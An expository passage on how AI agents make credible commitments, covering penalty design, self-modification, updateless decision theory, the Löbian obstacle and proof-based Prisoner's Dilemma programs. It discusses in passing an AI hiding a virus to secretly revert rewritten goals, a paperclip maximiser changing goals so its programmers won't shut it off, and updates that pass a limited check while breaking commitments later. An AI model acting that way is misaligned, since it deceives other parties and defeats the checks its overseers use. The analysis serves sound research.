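Errors about the committer's own payoffs matter too. If defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth only 2½ to the committer, perhaps because it would lose later business, then cooperating is already its best reply to cooperation. It needs to convince the responder of this but doesn't need to bind itself.

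A program can allow for such errors by requiring a margin in step 3. If each estimate of the responder's payoffs may be wrong by up to e, the difference between two estimates may be wrong by up to 2e, so compliance should look better than every alternative by more than 2e. In the Threat Game, compliance is better by 1, so the threat is safe only if e is below 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Combined Game, the margin is 2, so e must be below 1.

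If the committer can list the kinds of responder it might face and give each a probability, it can instead choose the commitment with the highest average payoff. As Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala note in *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (2009), earlier methods for computing mixed commitments assumed that these probabilities and all the payoffs were known. Finding the best mixed commitment this way is NP-hard, but with only a few types of responder and a small payoff table, a program can still try every rule. In the Threat Game, a committer that gives a probability of 3/4 to the responder who would comply and 1/4 to the one who would defy it expects 2¼ from the threat, slightly more than the 2 it gets without committing.

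## Choosing what to rewrite and making the change last

An agent that has found a profitable commitment has to decide which part of itself to rewrite. It can change its goals, for instance by adding a penalty for breaking its word, or keep them and add a rule that fixes its behaviour in one kind of game. Some decision theorists argue that it needs to do neither, because an agent with the right decision theory already acts as if it had committed. The responder has to judge whether an agent that could change itself once will later change back.

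### How large the penalty must be

A penalty keeps the committer to its word if it outweighs what the committer would gain by breaking it. Suppose the committer has announced a rule that answers each action r of the responder with f(r). Once the responder has played r, breaking the rule would gain the committer

t(r) = [ max over c of u(c, r) ] − u(f(r), r).

This temptation is zero wherever the rule prescribes the committer's best reply. A single penalty larger than the largest temptation in the game is enough to hold the committer to the whole rule.

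| Game | Reply to secure | Payoff from keeping the rule | Payoff from breaking it | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate with a cooperator | 3 | 4 | More than 1 |
| Chicken | Go straight at a driver who goes straight | 0 | 1 | More than 1 |
| Threat Game | Answer top with right | 0 | 2 | More than 2 |
| Combined Game | Answer a with x | 3 | 4 | More than 1 |
| Combined Game | Answer b with y | 1 | 2 | More than 1 |

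The penalty may need to be larger than the minimum, because the committer may have underestimated the temptation and the responder may try to increase it. In the Threat Game, a responder that has already played top gets 2 if the committer relents and 0 if it doesn't. If the players can pay each other, the responder will offer the committer up to 2 to relent, which raises the temptation from 2 to 4. Schelling's house buyer had a similar problem, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. An internal penalty removes the third party, but a small one still leaves the committer open to bribes.

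A very large penalty can make an agent carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it far more than expected. If carrying out the threat turns out to lower the agent's payoff by 100 instead of 2, an agent with a penalty of 3 for backing down will back down, but one with a penalty of 1,000 will go through with it. The agent abandons its commitment only when it would lose more by keeping it than by taking the penalty.

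Omohundro's example of a taste for revenge uses a bonus for retaliating, which can be too large. In the Threat Game, a bonus for answering top with right has to exceed 2 to outweigh the payoff from left. But if it exceeds 3, the committer's new goals value retaliation above the 3 it gets when the threat succeeds, so it would prefer to be defied and might provoke defiance. A penalty has no such upper limit, because it never makes any outcome more attractive.

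The agent could also give some weight w to the responder's payoff. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AI that cares only about making paperclips and adds its programmers' desires to its goals so that they won't turn it off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent like this keeps its promise if 3 + 3w > 4, so w must be above 1/3. In the Threat Game, it would need spite instead of concern, with w below −1, to prefer right after top. This approach fails in the Combined Game, because keeping the promise requires w to be above 1/3, while carrying out the threat requires 1 + w > 2 + 4w, so w must be below −1/3. No single value of w secures both replies, but a penalty above 1 for breaking its word does.

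### How much behaviour the change should cover

Making itself honest in everything can hurt an agent, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. The agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell.

If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and raids the fields. If everyone knows that it can't lie, the agent will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The attacker then leaves half the time and destroys the castle the other half. Suppose the agent values an untouched castle at 10, a raid at 8 and a destroyed castle at 0. It gets 8 if it can lie and 5 on average if it can't. Being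 unable to lie would be better only if the agent valued a raid at less than 5.

A broad penalty for giving in to blackmail is also hard to write, because it requires a definition of blackmail. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that refuses to settle for less than $80 looks like a blackmailer, but one that asks for $50 does not. Neither does a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The agent might also want to be able to bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

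A rule limited to one kind of game avoids these side effects. The agent could add an instruction to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the responder has already cooperated, and otherwise pursue its old goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) models self-modification similarly, as an action that forces the agent's reply to particular observations and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

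The limited rule is weak because the agent still prefers 4 to 3. Once the responder has cooperated, the agent would gain by deleting the rule, by classifying the game as something other than a Prisoner's Dilemma, or by having another program without the rule play for it. So the rule must be locked in a way that keeps the agent from removing or evading it.

A penalty gives the agent a reason to protect its own commitment. The agent judges plans by its current goals, so if the penalty is 2, it values deleting the penalty and then defecting at 4 − 2 = 2. It prefers to keep the penalty and cooperate, which gets it 3. Omohundro's argument that agents preserve their goals therefore applies to the new goals too. This works only if the penalty is for breaking the promise itself. If the agent just dislikes a low number somewhere in its memory, it can break its word and then change the number.

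An agent that faces one well-defined game and has a reliable lock therefore needs only a limited rule. An agent that faces a wide range of bargains does better with a penalty, preferably one that applies only to commitments it has explicitly announced, so that it can still stay silent or mislead elsewhere.

### Hired managers and evolved preferences

Economists have studied changes of goals in two settings where nobody edits code. One is strategic delegation, in which a player appoints a representative with different incentives to play on its behalf. John Vickers analysed this for firms in 1985, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

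In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. Without delegation, each firm sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16. Now one owner hires a manager whose contract rewards profit plus 3 for every unit sold, so the manager wants to sell more than the owner would. The rival sees the contract and cuts its own sales to 3, the manager sells 6, and the profit per unit falls to 3. The owner now earns 18 and the rival 9, so the owner makes more profit by giving control to someone who doesn't maximise profit.

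If the rival can't see the contract, it keeps selling 4 units. The manager then sells 5½ at a profit of 2½ per unit, and the owner earns only 13¾, less than it would without the manager. If both owners write the best visible contracts they can, both managers oversell and each firm earns about 11½.

In the literature on the evolution of preferences, natural selection takes the owner's place. People act on their preferences, but the material payoffs of the game determine which preferences spread. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game if they can't.

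The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose people who feel a penalty above 1 for defecting against a cooperator can recognise each other. They cooperate among themselves and get 3 each, but defect against anyone who lacks the penalty, who then gets 1. If nobody can see the difference, a person without the penalty can get 4 by defecting against people who expect cooperation, so selection favours those without it until everyone defects. Both literatures support Miller and colleagues' condition for AI systems, that others must be able to observe the new goals at least in part.

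### Decision theories that need no rewriting

The promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs binding because the committer reconsiders after the responder has cooperated. Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, the two most popular accounts of rational choice, both tell it to take the 4 at that point. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells the agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

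E[ u | my policy is π ].

A policy gives an action for every possible observation, and the agent calculates each policy's expected payoff from the probabilities it held before observing anything. If the responder can predict the policy, always defecting yields 1, while cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors yields 3. The agent therefore cooperates after the responder has cooperated, without changing its goals. In the Threat Game it would carry out the threat for the same reason. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is closely related and leads to a similar claim.

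The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

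Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, assuming the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every such policy, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour, and therefore the same payoff, without the modification.

Critics can object to this assumption. Suppose the responder can recognise a penalty written into the committer's goals but can't tell an updateless agent from an ordinary one that claims to be updateless. If the committer adds the penalty, the responder cooperates and the committer gets 3. If the committer relies on its decision theory instead, the responder defects and the committer gets 1. The committer would treat a cooperator the same way in both cases, but it gets more by adding the penalty, so an updateless agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself. The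 villain with a scanner in Miller and colleagues' example creates the same situation. Updateless reasoning gives an agent a reason to keep its word, but the responder still needs evidence that the agent reasons this way.

An earlier version, UDT 1.0, can also fail to coordinate its replies because it chooses each one separately. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and can end up with $5 instead of $10.

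The Combined Game can trap such an agent in the same way. Neither the promise nor the threat helps without the other, so an agent that expects to make neither sees no reason to add just one, and it gets 2 instead of 3. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it chooses its whole policy at once.

An updateless agent also depends heavily on its initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that for an agent with limited time to compute, these beliefs can be almost arbitrary, since it hasn't yet thought anything through. The commitments it would have made at that stage may be a poor guide to action. An agent that works out the game before binding itself avoids this problem, provided it can still bind itself before the responder chooses.

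### Changing back

An agent that changes its goals only to influence others would serve its old goals even better by convincing them of a change it never made. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent that wants to be trusted would then have a reason to adopt goals that others can easily verify.

A real change of goals can also be temporary. Before it changes, the agent could hide a virus near its code that later restores the old goals. The changed agent would not want this, so the reversion has to be involuntary. It may not even remember planting the virus, because its earlier self could have altered its memories. In Miller and colleagues' story, the reformed paperclip maximiser spends considerable computing resources searching itself for such a virus, and briefly considers destroying itself to be safe. Miller and colleagues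 expect many agents to take precautions like this, which means changing goals takes more resources. Others will still fear a reversion, so they will trust the changed agent less.

The payoffs determine how much the responder can doubt a commitment and still cooperate or comply. Let q be the probability the responder assigns to the committer reverting to its old goals before replying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the responder expects 3(1 − q) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if q is below 2/3. In the Threat Game, it gets 1 by complying and expects 2q from defying, so it complies only if q is below 1/2.

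An agent can also lose its original goals through changes it makes openly and willingly. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance binding, each changes its goals to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, expecting to get more of its own favourite product as a result. They then meet a powerful third agent that likes thumbtacks but hates paperclips and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

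Suppose war would leave the allies with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave them with no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. By the shared goals, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. The agent that began by caring only about paperclips now prefers the outcome with none. Each change was an improvement by the goals the agent had at the time, but the second reduced its payoff by its original goals from 40 to 0.

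The proposed safeguard is for the agent to add another penalty when it first changes its goals, an enormous disutility for any later change that would be a loss by its original goals. If it repeats this at every change, it will only make changes that look like improvements by all the goals it has ever had. In the example, it would refuse the third agent's demand.

The original goals might also favour limiting how many restrictions later versions can add, since too many could block useful changes. But provisions that let old goals influence future changes can make other agents trust the agent less. The thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust an ally whose new weight on thumbtacks could easily disappear at the next change. It wants that weight to be as hard to remove as the old weight on paperclips.

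### Why an agent can't vouch for an equally strong successor

To make a commitment last, the agent has to check each new version of itself before handing over control. The strictest check is a proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal theory T that the action is safe, where "safe" could mean that the action keeps the agent's promise. The agent considers building a successor that also acts only on safety proofs in T.

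The agent knows that the successor will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude, before seeing any of these proofs, that every action the successor might take is in fact safe. So the agent has to prove, within T, that whatever T proves about safety is true.

It can't do this in general. By Löb's theorem, which the next section explains, a theory T that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. If it could prove this for every statement, it would also prove false ones. The agent may be able to vouch for a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor can vouch only for one with a still weaker theory, so each generation loses reasoning power.

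Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their work on tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. They present technical ways around it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), but consider the underlying puzzles only partly solved. In one construction, each agent trusts its successor's proofs on the condition that an unspecified number k is positive, and k falls by one with each generation. Seen from outside, k can be arbitrarily large, so the line can continue for any number of generations. But the agent never learns whether k is positive, and it is unclear what k would represent in a real agent.

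The obstacle extends beyond agents that prove theorems about arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

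In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests a more practical way to reduce the difficulty, which is to let the successor only think while the original agent keeps control of action. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. An agent making a promise could keep the code that enforces the promise outside the part it can edit, which would also give a limited rule the lock it needs.

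### Trusting a successor and trusting another player

Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* connected the Löbian obstacle to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on; otherwise it is a loser. X can also find out whether any given statement is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

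Every program Slepnev considers says yes to chocolate. They differ in which successors they accept, and he matches each rule with a way of playing the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players can read each other's code:

| X accepts Y if | Matching way to play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always defect | X wins but can never change |
| Y has the same code as X | Cooperate only with an exact copy | X wins but rejects Y over any difference in code |
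| PA proves that Y is a winner | Simulate the opponent | X wins but rejects itself |
| PA proves that if X is a winner, so is Y | Cooperate on proof, applied naively | X accepts every loser |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Cooperate on proof, applied with care | X wins and accepts itself |

The fourth rule looks reasonable but fails. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate:

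1. If X accepts Y, then X is a loser, because it has accepted one.
2. If X is a loser, the statement "if X is a winner, so is Y" is true, because its first half is false.
3. So if PA could prove that X accepts Y, it could also prove this statement, and X would accept Y.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that X accepts Y, and X does accept it.

The fifth rule avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X can't lose in one step, because it always accepts chocolate. Any successor it accepts can't lose in fewer steps than X, so the successor can't lose in one step either. Therefore X can't lose in two. The same argument excludes three steps, four steps and every higher number, as long as everything PA proves is true. X accepts itself because it can't lose in fewer steps than itself.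 It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

A committer can replace "says yes to chocolate" with "answers cooperation with cooperation". It would then accept a rewrite only if it could prove that the new version can't break the promise in fewer steps than the current one. This rule keeps the promise but allows other improvements.

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (June 2017), Slepnev proposed more generally that an agent evaluate a suggested change to itself with the same code it uses to evaluate an opponent. His reason was that cooperating with another player and building a successor both require an agent to predict a program that may be as complex as itself. If he is right, a good theory of cooperation between programs is also a theory of stable self-modification, and the two problems must be about equally hard.

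A commenter objected that an agent knows the goals of a successor it has built, while another player can show the agent fake code. Another commenter added that the agent can run the successor in a test environment and inspect it in detail, although it may still not be able to work out everything the code implies. The comparison therefore applies only when the code is genuine. When a committer rewrites itself, its old self has to be sure what the new code will do, and the responder has to be sure that this code is really running.

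### Later work on lasting changes

James Payor returned to Slepnev's chocolate problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). His first program accepts a successor if it can prove that every later program in the chain will take the chocolate, but it can't accept itself. He then weakened what it has to prove. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is also good. The new program can accept itself because it accepts only successors it has proved good. Payor calls the solution brittle. For example, the new program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, though such a successor seems just as trustworthy.

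Probabilistic reasoning may also avoid the problem. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it. Demski and colleagues build on this to prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if all it knows about its later choices is that they will follow its decision rule.

The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one of the agent's replies. The agent must also not underestimate the value of its best future choice, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for error in this estimate. If the error is at most ε, modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The note argues that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

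A developer or an agent is more likely to check an update with tests or an automated reviewer than with a proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no check that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and start from a program that scores 0. The proposed update runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check approves it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way, because the update improves the score only if it is rejected. A randomised check with an error rate of at most one third can't exist either.

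This matters less to a committer than to an agent that wants to improve as fast as possible. The theorem excludes only a check that approves every good update and rejects every bad one. A committer can give up some improvements to make its promise last, so it can use a check that never approves a bad update but rejects many good ones, such as a rule to accept only exact copies.

Moser and colleagues also show that a check can find an improvement whenever one is available if it measures performance over a limited running time and chooses from a finite list of updates. But the improvement is guaranteed only in the measured score, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score while lowering the true one. For example, a check that covers only the first thousand games will approve a version of the agent that keeps its commitment in all of them and breaks it in the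 next.

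## Writing a program that cooperates on proof

The Prisoner's Dilemma rewards a promise to answer cooperation with cooperation. A committer that moves last can keep this promise by looking at what the responder did. In a program game the two programs act at the same time, so each has to predict the other's move by reading the other's code.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that Tennenholtz used is very simple: it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program before Tennenholtz. To make the comparison, CliqueBot has to refer to its own full text, which it can do with a standard technique called quining.

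Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, the two programs would otherwise behave identically, but their texts now differ, so each defects and gets 1. The same happens if one programmer writes in Python and the other in C++. CliqueBot could carry a list of other programs to accept, but its author would have to know them all in advance and make sure that each would cooperate in return. An agent that keeps rewriting itself would stop matching its entry on the list at every update.

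### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof instead of a matching text. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. PA deals only with whole numbers, but logicians can code any text as a number, so PA can express statements such as "program X cooperates with program Y".

FairBot's move is easy to work out against simple opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates and PA can prove it, so FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot always defects, so if PA proves only true statements, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. CliqueBot defects against FairBot because their codes differ, so FairBot again finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

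Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other, and both searches look bound to fail. Critch reports that he and the dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this all got it wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

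In fact the two FairBots cooperate. Slepnev was the first to show this, using the theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed in arithmetic, that PA has a proof of φ. Löb's theorem is

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it had a proof, then PA can prove φ itself. This limit keeps an agent from vouching for an equally strong successor. Critch illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the hypothesis is false, PA should not be able to prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", because it could then prove the hypothesis too.

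The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves this sentence, then φ is true." A standard result in logic guarantees that PA contains such a sentence. The argument then runs entirely inside PA:

1. By construction, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → φ.
2. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then it proves □Ψ → φ, by step 1. It also proves □Ψ, because PA can check any proof it has. Together these give a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
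3. The theorem assumes □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → φ.
4. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
5. PA can check that proof too, so it proves □Ψ. By step 3, it proves φ.

For most statements φ, the assumption □φ → φ can't be proved, because a proof of φ doesn't cause φ to happen. But if a proof exists that FairBot's opponent cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates as a result.

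Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues give this derivation, based on Slepnev's:

1. □B → A and □A → B. PA can read this off the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This follows from step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
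4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

So there is a proof that each FairBot will cooperate. Each finds the proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and get 3. Neither has to act first, because the proof doesn't depend on either having acted.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. PA would first have to show that a proof of defection leads to defection. But FairBot defects only if PA has no proof of cooperation, so PA would have to show that it can't have proofs of both. That would mean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The outcome is cooperation because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of cooperation and defects otherwise.

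The derivation uses only what each program does when a proof exists, so it doesn't matter how the programs are written. A FairBot in Python cooperates with one in C++. They can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share enough basic arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that assumes the opposite. However, the false axiom allows this FairBot to be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction will always defect, but FairBot could use its axiom to "prove" that the opponent cooperates, and would then cooperate and get 0.

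### What FairBot guarantees

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is therefore unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

A player facing FairBot can therefore never get 4. It gets 3 if both programs cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if its own program cooperates but FairBot can't prove it. Submitting another FairBot gets the player 3, the most it can get, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

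If the committer turns itself into FairBot first and the responder sees this, the responder can easily get FairBot to cooperate by submitting a cooperative program simple enough for FairBot to prove that it cooperates. Even CooperateBot will do. FairBot defects against a responder that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse. It also has no code to analyse if the responder is a person.

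### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, because many things that aren't agents behave like CooperateBot once someone writes down the payoffs. They give the joking example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but is very unlikely to, so in a sense it is cooperating. Nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. Someone who does care about the other side can include that concern in the payoffs, and the game may then stop being a Prisoner's Dilemma.

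Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if it passes two tests:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second makes it defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

The second test needs the stronger system because it asks for a proof that some other search will fail. Take FairBot as the opponent:

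1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
3. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.
4. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

The proof can't get past step 4 in PA alone, so with PA in both tests, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself. With PA+1 in the second test, FairBot and the copies both pass it. The first test then works just like FairBot's, and Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation.

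The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. Only CliqueBot ever beats it, and only against another CliqueBot.

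PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program checks only how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. A less contrived example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against it and PrudentBot scores 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but such cases kept them from finding a useful definition of the best program.

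### Searching with a budget

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, can't run on a computer. They defect if no proof exists, but there are infinitely many possible proofs, so a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. Barasz and colleagues can still calculate how such programs would play against each other, and wrote software that does so.

A program that has to act needs a proof budget, the greatest length of proof it will search for. Critch and colleagues call the version of FairBot with a budget of k characters DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It is easier to read as DupocBot. With a budget of ten characters, it can't prove anything useful, so it always defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove simple facts, such as that DefectBot defects.

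The original form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to DupocBot, because a proof that is longer than the budget has no effect on what it does. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙ φ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, if there is a number k₁ such that

⊢ for every k > k₁, □ₙ p(k) → p(k), where n = f(k),

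then there is a number k₂ such that

⊢ for every k > k₂, p(k).

The function f must be computable, keep increasing, and grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of k, which is about the number of characters needed to write k down. The theorem also requires, among other things, that the proof system can confirm a proof is valid without using much more space than the proof itself.

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy", and let f(k) = k. If a proof of p(k) fits within k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This satisfies the theorem's condition, so DupocBot cooperates with its copy whenever its budget is above k₂.

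The theorem guarantees that k₂ exists but doesn't give its size, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the required proof lengths as an open problem. A committer that guesses too low loses little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both programs defect and get 1 each, as they would have without any commitment.

The two programs don't need the same budget or the same code. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation no longer than

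k + G(length of the opponent's code).

The allowance G gives the program more room to reason about longer opponents. Critch proves that any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if G grows fast enough and both budgets are large enough.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The simplest search tries every text in alphabetical order, and with 100 possible characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters. But the theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a smarter search could already cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the two programs could differ.

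The result also holds when the programs act somewhat randomly. Suppose a program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the budget is large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

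CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it can prove within its budget that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It seems the nicer of the two because it never defects against a cooperator, whereas DupocBot is only guaranteed not to be exploited.

Yet two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with the two actions swapped. A short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by the bounded theorem it does defect. With very small budgets, two CupodBots would find no proof and would cooperate.

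Critch and colleagues argue that if two companies or other institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, opening their books to each other may destroy the cooperation. They suggest that such institutions consider switching to a rule like DupocBot's before becoming transparent. An agent that plans to reveal its code has the same reason to defect unless it can prove the other agent will cooperate.

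Other programs look for a proof of a conditional statement. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With large budgets, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and so do CIMCIC and DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Two DIMCIDs defect against each other, and so do DIMCID and CupodBot.

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot must then be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. Critch and colleagues considered the symmetry argument not quite valid, since swapping the two actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

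### A proof system that treats both actions alike

Duclaux and colleagues make the argument valid by completely specifying a suitable proof system, which they call S. Critch and colleagues had only listed properties that the system should have. S consists of PA, two extra symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

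Because S treats both actions alike, swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This settles the pairing:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Swapping the actions turns one of these statements into the other, so with equal budgets either both searches succeed or both fail.
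3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, and S proves only true statements.
4. So both searches fail, and both programs take their default action. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

In the running example, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, so the result holds at every budget, not just large ones. But the result depends on S, and a system that treats the two actions differently would need a separate argument.

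Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The printed answer was that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. In fact, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Let p stand for "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and q for "this opponent defects against DIMCID":

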